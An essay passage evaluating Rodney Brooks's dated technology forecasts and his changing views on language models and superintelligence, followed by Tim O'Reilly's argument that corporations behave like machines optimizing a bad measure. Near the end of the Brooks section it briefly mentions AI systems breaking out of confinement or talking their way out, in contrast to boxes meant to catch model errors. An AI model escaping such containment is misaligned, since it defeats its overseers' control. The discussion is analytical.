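Brooks was very lucky. A "no earlier than" (NET) date of 2023 is wrong if the predicted event happens in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Brooks answered that the public had heard of ChatGPT that December, but it only became the big thing during 2023. That is reasonable for a forecast about what people generally agree on.

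The words "beyond deep learning" are a bigger problem because language models are deep learning, as Brooks explained in January 2026, when he described them as many more layers of the same kind of network. By the standard he set in 2022, he had earned the bad grade. He does have a defense from 2018, when a reader named Yann objected in the comments that the general idea of deep learning was not going away. Brooks agreed, and said he meant only that the hype around it would burst and that AI would have a "new poster child" within a few years. On that reading, language models qualify, because students, investors and politicians did turn to them.

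Brooks deserves credit for predicting when the fashion in AI would change. But he had already seen the relevant technology in January 2022, and he wrote then that it was not nearly as important as people imagined.

His comments on language models became more positive over the next two years, but he did not change his conclusion. In January 2024 he suggested that they might already have passed their peak of hype, and he told readers to prepare for a possible AI winter, another collapse in interest and funding, which did not come soon after. In his January 2025 scorecard, published on the same page as his *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), he called the models' facility with language amazing but insisted that people were not about to lose their jobs to them, in offices or anywhere else. By January 2026 he saw "real progress" in coding assistants, which he called an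 important but narrow use.

These remarks about niches, hype and winters were forecasts too, like those in the table, but they had no dates, so he never had to color-code them.

### A taxi without a driver

In 2018 Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked in a major US city, or even in part of one, before 2032. By January 2025 Waymo, Google's sister company, was running a service in San Francisco that looked and felt exactly like that. Brooks acknowledged this and noted that it had come eight years earlier than he predicted.

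Brooks introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing", instead of coloring the forecast red. It covers an achievement that looks like what he said would take much longer but was not done in the way everyone had expected. Usually, a company promised a machine that would work alone and then quietly employed people to help it.

Brooks had taken almost forty rides in 2023 with Cruise, a Waymo competitor owned by General Motors, and believed that the cars were driving themselves. He learned about the helpers that November, when the New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 workers per vehicle and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive replied that people were assisting the cars only 2 to 4 percent of the time, that many requests were quick confirmations, and that the staffing figure included cleaners and mechanics. Brooks was embarrassed that the company had fooled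 him.

Waymo uses remote helpers too, though they advise the car rather than steer it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars blocked intersections because so many had stopped at dark traffic lights to request human confirmation. Waymo also pays people around $20 through an app for tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

In a comment dated January 2019, long before Waymo's success, Brooks wrote that driverless means no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely," so he did not invent this strict definition to rescue his forecast. He also had a good reason for it, since companies wanted driverless taxis to avoid paying drivers, and a car that needs a person watching it all the time saves them nothing.

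But that reason suggests that the number of cars one person can look after is a better test than whether anyone ever helps. At twenty cars per person, the company has eliminated most of the cost of drivers and the economic promise has largely come true, but at one car per person it hasn't come true at all. Brooks now says that the rate of human intervention will decide whether these services survive. The companies don't publish that rate, so outsiders can't tell how close Waymo is to fulfilling the promise. For passengers, though, what he ruled out before 2032 had arrived by 2024, so a fair grade would be half wrong. Brooks explained his new category in July 2026, when he wrote, "I do want to claim accuracy in my predictions."

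In the same post he relaxed his definition for a different row, the forecast that no such service would operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He would now count services with remote operators, as long as no safety driver sat in the front. This made the forecast easier to refute, but the risk was small. Waymo was in five cities at the end of 2025 and he expected it to reach ten in 2026, so it would have had to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. If he had applied the relaxed definition to the 2032 row, he would have had to color it red, unless he relied on his other complaint, that Waymo still stops in fewer places than a human driver would.

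The date in one of Brooks's driverless taxi predictions has changed without explanation. In 2018 he wrote that the first limited service in a major city would come no earlier than 2022, and he repeated that date in January 2021. Since January 2022 the entry has given the date as no earlier than 2021, although he says he has never altered the text of his predictions. The change looks like a copying error, and it does not affect the verdict because, by his reckoning, no such service existed in 2021 either.

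### Clearing out the tables

In his July 2026 post, Brooks retired the three long tables because fewer and fewer dates were coming due and many of the technologies had developed in ways nobody expected in 2018. He will still report every January on the same three fields and mention each old forecast when its date comes up, along with five new ones for the decade to 2036.

Before putting the tables away, he called seven predictions early:

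- no driverless taxis in 50 big cities before 2028;
- no city district reserved for driverless cars before 2027;
- electric cars below 30 percent of US car sales until at least 2027;
- no general robot helper for the elderly before 2028;
- no robots delivering packages inside the front door before 2028;
- no regular orbital flights for paying customers before 2027;
- tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026.

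The first six are NET predictions, and he scored all of them as correct. The last, a BY prediction, failed. Virgin Galactic had not flown since June 2024, and in January 2026 Blue Origin paused its tourist flights for two years to work on getting people to the Moon. Brooks introduced his two spaceflight predictions by saying that unexpected events guaranteed he was correct, but at the end of the discussion he conceded that he had been too optimistic about the BY prediction.

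Brooks judged his two robot predictions dated "no earlier than" (NET) 2028 eighteen months ahead, on the grounds that there had been no real visible progress in more than eight years. He is very probably right, but judging a NET date early replaces an observation with another forecast, and he had set out to wait until the dates arrived.

After Brooks cleared out his list, 19 predictions remained open: nine about cars, seven about AI and robotics, and three about spaceflight. Five of them are marked NIML ("not in my lifetime"). The taxi prediction for 2032 is not among the 19, so he evidently considers it settled.

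### Why "no earlier than" is a comfortable bet

The AI table has 14 rows but 20 dates, because some rows have several. The results below are based on Brooks's own verdicts up to July 2026. A NET counts as right if the event had not happened before the year he named.

| Kind of date | In the table | Settled | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| NET | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| BY | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| No label ("deployed systems: 2025") | 1 | 1 | 0 |
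| NIML | 1 | 0 | – |

Brooks got 88 percent of the settled NET dates right, and all four of the settled BY dates. If the unlabeled date was really a BY date, his BY record falls to four out of five.

Both figures are somewhat misleading. Three of the four successful BY dates were about people complaining about deep learning, including the one that had already come true. His BY dates for hardware did worse. Two of the four in the spaceflight table failed. One was for weekly tourist flights, and the other was for two American companies having carried people into orbit by 2022, which failed because of Boeing's delays. Four of the seven successful NET dates are right because the predicted event has not happened at all.

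A NET forecast is right if the event comes late or never, but a BY forecast can be wrong because of a short delay. Suppose Nina and Otto each make predictions in 2018 about five inventions, to be checked in 2050. Nina writes NET 2035 for all five without studying them, while Otto studies each one closely and gives it a BY date.

| Invention | Arrives | Nina (NET 2035) | Otto |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | Wrong | BY 2025, right |
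| B | 2036 | Right | BY 2035, wrong |
| C | 2039 | Right | BY 2038, wrong |
| D | 2046 | Right | BY 2044, wrong |
| E | Never | Right | BY 2049, wrong |

Nina scores four out of five and Otto scores one. Nina does better simply because she chose a distant date and inventions tend to be late. But Otto was within two years on every invention that arrived, while Nina was eleven years off on two of them, so Otto's predictions would have been more useful to anyone planning a factory.

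Someone who wrote NET 2019 for every prediction would do even better, with all five right. The nearer a NET date is, the less it rules out, so Brooks's NET 2048 for the dog is a bold forecast that thirty years of research could refute. His NET 2025 for a laboratory demonstration of package delivery was much less bold.

Brooks has a good answer to all this: he was arguing with people who predicted that technologies would arrive by a given date. In January 2026 he reviewed 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. The deadlines for 18 had passed, and by his definition of self-driving, none of those had come true, even late. When Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every one of them, but Tesla had none on the road that year. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI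 and self-driving cars?* (2024) likewise contrasted his record with Musk's failed promises. "Not before 2022" is a useful prediction when an industry is promising "by 2020", and it took some nerve to make in 2018, when many people called him a pessimist.

Brooks has been more accurate than the boosters, at least on cars and robots. He didn't score himself against careful forecasters who expected fast progress, so we can't tell how he would compare with them. The test would have been harder if he had given both a NET and a BY date more often, because he could then have been wrong in either direction. Only two rows of the AI table have both. He could also have added probabilities, because a reader can't tell whether he was almost sure of a NET date or gave it about even odds.

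Brooks has questioned how much credit he deserves for some of his correct predictions. In January 2022 he discussed two ideas he had thought practical, special freeway lanes for driverless cars and garages where cars park themselves. As he predicted, neither had happened, but only because nobody was working on them. He asked, "do I really deserve credit for predicting they wouldn't happen for a while?" In 2026 he expected to check off his forecasts about people on Mars as "having been not wrong."

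He also doesn't read his NET dates as strictly as his rules allow. In July 2026 he wrote that his dates for home robots in 2030 and 2035 were in "real danger" because no laboratory had shown one. Under his rules, a NET date is still right if the robot arrives late. He must also think of these dates as rough estimates of when things will happen, as many of his readers do. That explains how he could mark most of his settled dates right and still conclude in January 2026 that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, since many of those dates were too early as estimates.

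Brooks's scorecards are still the most useful record any of the five has left for checking his reasoning. Kelly and Brand founded Long Bets, but neither they nor Lanier and O'Reilly have graded a dated list of their own predictions every year. Brooks keeps his old scorecards online, so anyone can look up what he wrote in 2022, which is the best evidence against his 2024 claim of victory.

A reader named Kevin suggested in 2018 that the order of the inventions mattered more than their dates, and Brooks has done well by that measure. Brooks expected fluent conversation first, partly because devices such as the Amazon Echo were already in people's homes, then delivery and household robots, and dexterous robot hands later. Conversation did come first, and delivery and household robots still have trouble with stairs.

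### No row for AGI

None of Brooks's 20 dates is for AGI, superintelligence or human extinction. The closest is for the robot that understands people as a six-year-old does, but a program could do most intellectual work without a body or that kind of understanding. None of the dates is for writing software, proving theorems or doing research either, though these abilities matter most to an intelligence explosion and are the ones in which AI has advanced furthest. If Brooks had put dates on them in 2018, we would have a much better test of his judgment about AI.

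Brooks wrote below the table that there would be no general intelligence that could suddenly do all sorts of things people can do, only "point solutions for a long, long time to come," meaning machines that each do one job. He also estimated that the field was less than 1 percent of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability, but admitted that he had made the number up. His remark still describes robots fairly well, but not language models, since the same model can translate a contract, write a program and explain a medical scan. His scores don't include this failure because the remark gave no date.

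Brooks's predictions about robots have some bearing on the danger. People have some protection against extinction while AI depends on them to maintain its power supply and hardware, and Brooks has good evidence that robots won't take over that work for some years.

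## What did language models change in Brooks's view of AI?

Brooks's tables of dates leave out superintelligence, but his essays give his reasons for not fearing it. About a year after ChatGPT came out, he admitted that it had refuted one of his old arguments about machines and language. He has kept most of his other arguments and now makes some of them more strongly.

### Two ways to overestimate a machine

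In his 2014 article on Robohub, Brooks told people who feared malevolent AI to "relax. Chill." His main reason, which Wei (2014) quoted in *Human-level AI always 25 years away*, was that they confused real progress in one part of AI with the far larger task of building a machine with feelings and intentions. He thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years." Deep learning could pick out cats in photographs or warn that part of a jet engine was about to fail. But in a passage that the blog post *Some AI items* (2014) reproduced, he denied that faster chips alone would turn these abilities into human-level intelligence.

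Three years later, he listed seven errors that people make when they predict the future of AI. He blamed them for several fears, including the fear that an AI with different values from ours might try to destroy us (quoted in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future*, 2017).

One mistake is to infer broad competence from a single good performance. Brooks described it in a 2015 answer for Edge, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, and again in the 2017 essay, where he imagined someone who looks at a photograph and says it shows people playing frisbee in a park. We assume that this person also knows what shape a frisbee is, roughly how far people can throw one and whether anyone can eat it. A program in 2017 could produce the same caption without being able to answer any of those questions.

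Any current chatbot can answer all of these questions, so the example is out of date, but the warning is still sound. A machine can have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people. Brooks warned only against overestimating machines, but people who judge a model by its silliest mistake underestimate it for the same reason. A person who can't count the letters in a word will not prove a new theorem, but a language model might.

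The other error is to assume that exponential growth will continue. Brooks's example was Apple's iPod music player, whose $400 model held 10 gigabytes in 2002 and 160 in 2007. If its memory had doubled every year for another decade, it would have held about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but Apple's best phone that year held 256. Growth had stopped because people could already carry all the music they wanted. Brooks added that deep learning's breakthrough in 2012 was an isolated event after decades of work, and that there is no law for how often such events occur.

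In *The Myth Buster*, a Newsweek interview, he said that exponentials "can't operate forever because you'd eat up the universe ultimately." That is true, but it doesn't show that growth will stop before machines overtake people, and neither does Kelly's point that intelligence must be finite. Customers had enough music at 160 gigabytes, but it is hard to imagine them ever having enough programming or scientific research. A shortage of money, power or ideas would have to stop the growth instead, and any of these might.

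Brooks reported one case of exponential growth that did continue. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when he made his 2018 predictions and 582 times eight years later. He wrote that he had not foreseen this growth of 38 percent a year in heavy machinery.

Brooks still stands by both arguments. He also wrote in his 2017 essay that having plenty of computing power did not mean we were close to programs that could do AI research. He was right that computing power alone was not enough, but programs now do a growing share of that research.

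### GPT-4 and the wolf

OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT, in March 2023. Brooks responded that month in *What Will Transformers Transform?*, repeating his January advice to calm down. He expected valuable tools and a lot of damaging misuse. He also listed about 25 techniques that people had thought would soon lead to human-level AI, from the search programs of the 1960s to IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. Almost all had eventually proved useful, but never in the way people first imagined.

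He also said that "perhaps" he had it wrong this time and was just "a grumpy old guy who thinks he's seen it all".

The best reply to Brooks's list of false alarms came from the economist Bryan Caplan, who had been winning bets by the same reasoning. After ChatGPT got a D on his midterm, Caplan bet that no AI would earn an A on his exams before 2029. Three months later, GPT-4 got an A. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On overexcitable children*, quoted Caplan's reaction: "AI enthusiasts have cried wolf for decades. GPT-4 is the wolf." Caplan wasn't answering Brooks, but he had the same false alarms in mind and decided they were no longer enough to dismiss the enthusiasts' claims.

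Both men could be reasonable, as a simple calculation shows. After 25 false alarms, a standard rule of thumb puts the chance that the next alarm is real at 1 in 27. If the new system then passes a test that every real breakthrough would pass but only one in 20 false ones would, the odds rise from 1:26 to 20:26, or about a 43 percent chance. A long record of hype justifies initial doubt, but enough direct evidence can outweigh it. The two men disagreed about how much evidence GPT-4 provided.

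Brooks concluded from ChatGPT's failures that language models "cannot reason" and have no model of the world. In one exchange he reprinted, a user told ChatGPT that a table didn't fit in a car because it was too small, and asked what was too small. ChatGPT answered that the table was, and then agreed that a smaller car might help. The failures were real, but Brooks's conclusion was much too broad because he inferred a general inability from them, as one might with a person. A person who said such things about a table would be hopeless at mathematics, but language models have since proved theorems.

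That spring he told IEEE Spectrum that language models were "a little surprising", according to KOAA, a Colorado television station. He thought they showed how much of human language is rote. Futurism quoted him as saying in the same interview that the models are good at "saying what an answer should sound like", which is different from what the answer should be. In 2024 he was still warning that people judge a program's competence as they would a person's, OODA Loop reported.

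The March post also made nine predictions for the years to 2030, including that Wikipedia would become the standard authority on almost everything because people check it, that misinformation campaigns would multiply, and that new software resembling existing software would become easier to build. Brooks also predicted that no viable robot would make serious use of GPT models, because a model's words have no connection to the physical world. He compared a robot taking orders from one to a person listening to Klingon. A reader called this short-sighted and predicted that language models joined to vision models would solve both driving and robotic manipulation. Brooks replied that he wrote to educate people who fall for hype every time, but he didn't address the reader's prediction. By January 2026 he listed models that combine vision, language and action among the field's "darling technologies",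 though he still doubted that they would deliver.

Brooks also claimed that successful AI systems always have a person somewhere in the loop. He included chess, saying that an expert with a computer beats any computer alone. That was once true, but by 2023 a human partner added little or nothing to the best programs.

### A real Chinese Room

Brooks revised his views most at the end of 2023, in *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink*. One of the three was the Turing test, which he thought had quietly stopped mattering. Another was Noam Chomsky's theory that children can learn grammar only because they are born with a universal grammar. In the early 2000s, Brooks had shouted at Chomsky's followers in MIT hiring meetings, where they insisted that statistical methods would never produce anything useful about language. He wrote that ChatGPT proved them wrong, but that a child learns from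 far fewer words and may still need some inborn help.

The third was harder on Brooks himself. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person uses the rules to choose which symbols to copy out in reply, and passes back answers that make sense to the people outside. Searle argued that the person understands nothing, and that a computer running a program doesn't either.

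In a 2002 book, Brooks gave two replies to the Chinese room argument. He said that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person in the room doesn't, just as no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands it. He also called the example ludicrous, because a person would need decades to work through the rules, and said that our reluctance to credit anything so slow with understanding is no evidence about a fast computer.

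ChatGPT is the fast computer in Brooks's 2002 argument. He typed in a question in Chinese about the artist Ai Weiwei, and people told him the reply was in perfectly good Chinese. By that argument, he should have said that ChatGPT understands Chinese, but he still believed that it didn't, because it had no experience of the physical world. He admitted that his old and present selves were "not being intellectually coherent".

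Brooks and others had also argued for decades that human language rests on experience outside language, so a program without such experience could not consistently use language like a human. ChatGPT did so well enough for most everyday conversation. Brooks called these arguments "challenged or broken" and wrote that he didn't yet know how to fix them.

The admission also affects Brooks's argument about superintelligence. He built his career on the idea that intelligence grows out of a body acting in the world, which suggests that machines will have to match simpler animals before they can match humans. In an interview with the writer Martin Ford, published by Packt before ChatGPT, he said that the field had nothing nearly as good as an insect, "so I'm not afraid of superintelligence showing up anytime soon." Language models can write programs and pass exams, while robots still struggle with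 things that an insect can do. If a machine can do intellectual work without first matching an animal's physical abilities, the lack of robots as capable as insects is no guide to how far off superintelligence is.

Brooks has therefore narrowed his claim about experience of the world. He used to apply it to fluent language, and he now applies it to understanding and to robots. He has plenty of evidence for the claim about robots, but it is difficult to say what would count as evidence about understanding, since he already grants that language models are fluent and denies that fluency is enough.

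### "No and yes"

In the January 2026 scorecard, Brooks asked himself whether he had seen language models coming and answered, "No and yes." He had been lucky with his forecast that a next big thing would arrive between 2023 and 2027, but he had no idea it would be language models. He explained that he had been predicting how fast research, hype, deployment and economic change proceed, not exactly what people would invent.

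That answer is honest, but its two halves aren't equally important. His forecast would also have come true if the next big thing had been a better way to recognize faces. He didn't predict what the invention would be able to do, and the danger of superintelligence depends on what machines can do. In September 2025 he called the successes of machine learning, language models among them, "head spinning for most researchers, including me."

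Brooks doesn't seem to have become less sure of what comes next, though being that surprised gave him a reason to be. In January 2025, he wrote that we were not on the verge of eliminating coding as a job or replacing scientists with AI programs (in a list quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

### Boxing in the models

Brooks now explains language models as he did in 2023. He says they learn how likely each word is to come next, not facts, so they produce something that sounds like an answer whether or not it is one. He cites lawyers and judges whose chatbots invented precedents. He also describes asking ChatGPT how to adapt one of his programs for Apple's new M1 chip. In his 2026 version, it named library functions that didn't exist and then apologized. In what seems to be the same story, told in March 2023, the instructions were correct, but for Apple's older machines. The advice was useless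 to him in both versions, and it came from a model that is now several generations old.

Brooks thinks the remedy is to surround a model with mechanisms that limit what it can say and do. "More training doesn't make things better necessarily," he wrote. "Boxing things in does." His best example was coding assistants, which no longer gave programmers the kind of trouble he had had. He called this real progress in a "high impact, but narrow" field.

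Coding assistants are an odd example for that argument because they improved through both methods. Companies boxed them in by making them run their code and read the error messages. But companies also trained the models much more heavily on programming problems that a computer can check automatically, and a program that passes its tests does more than sound right. Programming also isn't narrow in the sense most relevant to superintelligence, since it makes up much of AI research.

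Brooks's prediction about language models is one of five he made in March 2025 and repeated in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. He expects that models able to explain which data led to which outputs will be key to safe and sensible uses, an idea close to Lanier's. He also expects an arms race over the mechanisms that keep the models boxed in, most of which nobody has invented yet. He pointed to the links that Google's Gemini now attaches to its answers as an early sign of explainability, though these don't trace an answer to the training data.

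The prediction about neural computation starts from the age of the basic unit in today's networks. This unit, the artificial neuron, multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds the results and a threshold, and turns the sum into an output. For example, a neuron of the 1960 design might have two inputs with weights of 0.7 and 0.5 and a threshold of −1. If both inputs are 1, the sum is 0.2 and the neuron outputs +1. If either input is 0, the sum is negative and the output is −1, so this neuron detects whether both inputs are on. Training adjusts the weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them.

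Brooks thinks the artificial neuron used in language models is a very primitive version of a brain cell. He also thinks the approach is expensive, since training a leading model costs billions of dollars and the result is too big to run on a phone. (Smaller models do run on phones.) He expects researchers to find several promising replacements by 2036, but none that is clearly best.

The remaining three are about machines:

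- **Quantum computers:** the successful ones will imitate particular physical systems, for work in materials and physics, and won't be general-purpose computers.
- **Self-driving cars:** only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will matter in the United States, and how often people have to intervene will decide whether they make money.
- **Humanoid robots:** their dexterity in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and walking ones will be too dangerous to stand near unless someone invents new mechanisms.

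These predictions are bolder than many of his "no earlier than" dates because they say what will happen over a whole decade. They will also be harder to score, since people can disagree about what counts as pathetic or as a clear winner. Superintelligence could arrive in 2033 without refuting his prediction about language models. People who fear superintelligence also expect an arms race over how to contain language models.

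### Why robots won't learn to use their hands

In September 2025, Brooks published *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, his most detailed technical argument since ChatGPT's release. It argues against companies such as Tesla and Figure, which plan to sell humanoid robots that can take over any manual job from a person. Brooks called the idea that this would happen within decades "pure fantasy thinking". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that the company's humanoid could bring in $30 trillion. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) contrasted Brooks's phrase with Musk's vision.

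Brooks has an interest in the debate over humanoids, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why he doesn't build humanoids. He also has experience with them, since he began building humanoids at MIT in 1992 and later sold thousands with arms but no legs to factories. A slide from one of his 1998 talks contains much the same sales pitch that humanoid companies use today.

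Tesla and Figure intend to train their robots largely on video of people doing tasks. Machines learned to transcribe speech, label pictures and write text from huge collections of examples, so the companies expect that enough video will teach a robot to use its hands. Brooks answers that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a form that suited the job, often by copying human senses. Speech systems cut sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and sort it by frequency, using techniques from the telephone industry, which had worked out what a listener needs to hear. Image systems imitate the layout of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models break text into word fragments from a set of about 50,000 and turn each fragment into a long list of numbers, 12,288 of them in GPT-3.

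Engineers can't record, store or play back touch in anything like full detail, and video doesn't capture it. Brooks's best evidence that dexterity depends on touch comes from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, where a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she took four times as long and fumbled repeatedly, though she could see as well as before. Each human fingertip has about 1,000 pressure sensors, and the whole hand has about 17,000.

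He also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. They usually learn a rule that goes straight from what their sensors detect at this instant to the next movement. People seem instead to follow a plan, such as getting a key out of a bag, and use touch to adjust it as they go. A robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments.

Walking humanoid robots can also injure people when they fall. A humanoid keeps its balance with powerful motors that pump in energy when it starts to tip, and if it falls anyway, its metal limbs can hit someone hard. Larger robots are much more dangerous than small ones. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much, and Brooks estimates that it carries at least eight times the energy. It also falls twice as far, so it hits the ground with about sixteen times the energy. He advises people to stay three meters away from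 a full-size humanoid when it walks.

Several readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and holds a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from a factory worker's, and that the companies promise robots that can do everything a worker does. Another suggested that radar, ultrasound and other sensors could substitute for touch. Brooks didn't object, since he was criticizing training on ordinary video. A third, apparently from the robot maker Agility Robotics, said its 24-month plan for a robot that could safely work beside people was conservative. Brooks replied, "All future timelines are conservative until they are not."

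The best objection came from a reader playing devil's advocate. Skeptics had said that machines could never master language from text alone, because words refer to things outside the text. The reader argued that those skeptics were wrong, and that perhaps enough video will make up for the lack of touch in the same way. Brooks didn't reply there, though he had conceded the point about language two years earlier.

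Brooks could say that the cases differ. A language model learns to produce text from examples of text, but a robot hand has to produce forces, and a video of someone opening a jar shows the movement but not how hard the fingers press. The reader also pointed out that the internet already held an enormous amount of text, while nothing comparable exists for hands. These are good reasons to expect slow progress from video, but companies can also collect other data, as an MIT group has begun to do with a robot hand that a person controls by wearing a kind of glove.

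In January 2026, Brooks said he was confident that work on robot hands would rely on the wrong data and pursue the wrong target for at least ten years. He was less confident in his suggestion that learning might be the wrong approach altogether. He has become more pessimistic about robot hands. In 2018 he allowed that dexterous hands might be generally available from 2030, but he now rules out anything close to a human hand until after 2036. Six months after his January remarks, he dismissed most demonstrations of robots in homes as "humanoid theater", staged on tidy film sets with wide walkways and no people.

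Brooks said in Errol Morris's 1997 film *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control* that he liked to find something everyone was assuming "and negate that thing", a remark Fernholz quoted in *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, a New York Times profile. This method is good for finding neglected research ideas but riskier for forecasting, since people sometimes share an assumption because it is true.

### Four speeds

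In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published on 1 August 2026, Brooks argued that people make wild predictions because they see one part of a technology's history moving fast and expect the rest to keep up.

| Stage | How long it takes | His example |
|---|---|---|
| From research idea to solid laboratory result | 10 to 20 years, often longer | Modern artificial neurons date from 1960, language models from about 60 years later |
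| Hype | Very fast | San Francisco's buses had no ads for AI agents in mid-2025 and were covered in them a year later |
| Use on a large scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux dates from 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of large-scale use | Electricity in homes, air travel, shipping containers |

Brooks had made part of the case a year earlier in *Deployment at scale takes decades*, citing one of his own contributions to robotics, which took thirty years to start becoming practical. The new post also helps explain why the last few years have felt so fast. He wrote that once a technology works in the laboratory, a gold rush can follow, with major improvements every six months or so.

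A reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps taking ten years now compared with fifty for the car. Brooks told the reader "You are wrong," called this the "this time is different" mistake, and compared the reader to people who want to be alive when Jesus returns.

The reader deserved a better answer. Past cases give a good starting estimate, but they can't prove that the next case will match them, and some of Brooks's cases don't fit well. The first modern container ship sailed in 1956, and containers dominated trade between rich countries within about 25 years. More than a billion people were using AI four years after ChatGPT came out. Brooks could fairly reply that chatting with a model is different from rebuilding a business around it, and the rebuilding may be the slow part. But he used to allow for slow adoption, and now he treats it as a rule that applies to AI without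 exception. Like Kelly's similar argument, this rule is about customers, and a laboratory can build a dangerous system before it has any customers.

### The end of the world

In January 2023, Brooks told readers that the world was not about to end. In March he wrote that he stood by this and that the hype exaggerated "the utility and the threats" of GPT models. Both statements came before the May declaration on extinction.

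His reason was that the systems were weak. He didn't discuss what goals a strong one might have, so his answer depends entirely on how soon strong ones arrive. He took other dangers seriously, particularly large-scale misinformation and people relying on a model without realizing it. "Not around the corner" is a much weaker claim than his 2014 estimate of a few hundred years, but he was answering people who thought AGI had nearly arrived, so the wording doesn't show he had shortened his estimate. On this evidence, he has held his position.

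MIRI complained in 2015 that the debate was not about Bostrom's actual claims, and that complaint still applies. Brooks's advice to box models in happens to come close to those claims. Researchers who fear superintelligence have long discussed boxing too, but they mean confinement that a clever system can't break out of or talk its way out of. Brooks's boxes are meant to catch a model's mistakes, and they would have to be far stronger to hold a system that was trying to escape.

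## Why does Tim O'Reilly look for the danger in companies?

While Brooks wants engineers to constrain their models, O'Reilly has paid more attention to the companies that own the models, because he expects an AI to serve whatever goal its owner serves. He came to this view well before ChatGPT. In his 2017 book, *WTF? What's the Future and Why It's Up to Us*, he argued that the financial market was already a machine that people had built and could no longer control.

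### A machine for raising share prices

In *Our Skynet Moment*, a chapter available online from O'Reilly Media, O'Reilly saw more danger in what he named hybrid AI than in narrow AI, which does a single job, or AGI, which he called "still the stuff of science fiction". In hybrid AI, algorithms pool the knowledge and decisions of millions of people. Google Search is one example, since people teach it every time they click a link. The stock market is another, and by 2017 programs were making more than half of its trades.

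Such a system has a fitness function, a programmer's term for the measure it works to increase. O'Reilly described the history of the American economy as a series of fitness functions. After the Second World War, governments aimed for full employment. When inflation rose sharply in the 1970s, they aimed for stable prices instead. Meanwhile, the economist Milton Friedman argued that a company's only social responsibility was to make profits, and companies began to pay their managers largely in stock so that managers would want what shareholders wanted. In 1981 Jack Welch, the head of General Electric, announced that he would sell or close any business that did not lead its market and grow quickly. O'Reilly called this "our Skynet moment", after the computer network that turns on humanity in the Terminator films.

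He thought the damage was visible in what companies did with their money. From 2004 to 2013, Fortune 500 companies spent 51 percent of their profits buying back their own shares, which tends to raise their price, and paid out another 35 percent in dividends. That left 14 percent to invest in the business.

Facebook is a simpler example of this. In O'Reilly's account in *What’d I miss?* (January 2018), its designers hoped to bring friends closer together. They could not measure friendship, so they counted likes, comments and shares, and built a feed that showed people more of whatever got those responses. The figures below are invented.

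| Post | Minutes of attention | Benefit to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a road closure | 1 | 1 |
| News of an old friend | 2 | 4 |
| A friend's wedding photos | 4 | 8 |
| A false story that enrages the reader | 9 | −6 |

In the first three rows, attention and benefit rise together, so attention looks like a good thing to measure. But when someone writes the false story, a feed that ranks posts by attention puts it at the top. Nobody at the company wanted this, and the software has no bug. O'Reilly Media's *Maximizing paper clips* argues that financial software is likewise most dangerous when it works properly and raises short-term share prices regardless of everything else.

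A company that notices the harm could change the measure, but the people who would have to change it are paid according to it. O'Reilly added this point to his argument in 2023, when he pointed out that executives and board members, who are supposed to keep the stock price in perspective, hold options on the stock. Companies also resist correction from outside. Purdue Pharma, for example, lobbied regulators to limit the warnings to doctors about its opioid OxyContin.

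### Where the comparison breaks down

O'Reilly supplied some of the evidence against his own comparison. The outdoor retailer REI belongs to its members and had grown faster than its competitors. Vanguard, one of the largest investment firms, belongs to the funds it manages. The economist Laura Tyson warned him that small businesses, not listed corporations, provide most jobs. Even Welch had called the pursuit of shareholder value "a dumb idea" by 2009. Companies care a great deal about profit, but they don't maximize one number the way the feed in the table does.

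He also granted that capitalism had left the world better off, even with the wrong goal. Someone could take comfort from that, because even if companies are badly aimed machines, people have lived among them for generations and mostly become richer and healthier.

Companies have been manageable for reasons that might not apply to a superintelligence. Their employees can leak documents or refuse orders, and companies make decisions about as fast as the officials who regulate them. O'Reilly borrowed the phrase "slow AIs" for corporations from the science fiction writer Charlie Stross, and their slowness has greatly helped keep them under control. They also need customers. In a 2017 interview, Voices in AI's *Episode 51*, O'Reilly called this the ultimate constraint on automation, because if computers do all the work and nobody finds another way to pay people, nobody can buy what the computers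 make. An AI would not need customers if it could get its own electricity and chips.

The comparison is therefore a better guide to how a goal goes wrong than to how bad the result could be.

### "Isn't that the same?"

In 2015 O'Reilly had not denied that superintelligence was near, but in the 2017 interview he did. He repeated a remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng that worrying about it was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. When the host, Byron Reese, asked him which machines came close to being intelligent, he answered, "Nothing." He compared the fear of rogue AI to nail-biting, and to the Japanese films that turned the atom bomb into Godzilla. He thought people were anxious about inequality, privacy and the pace of change, and had invented the threat of rogue AI to represent those worries.

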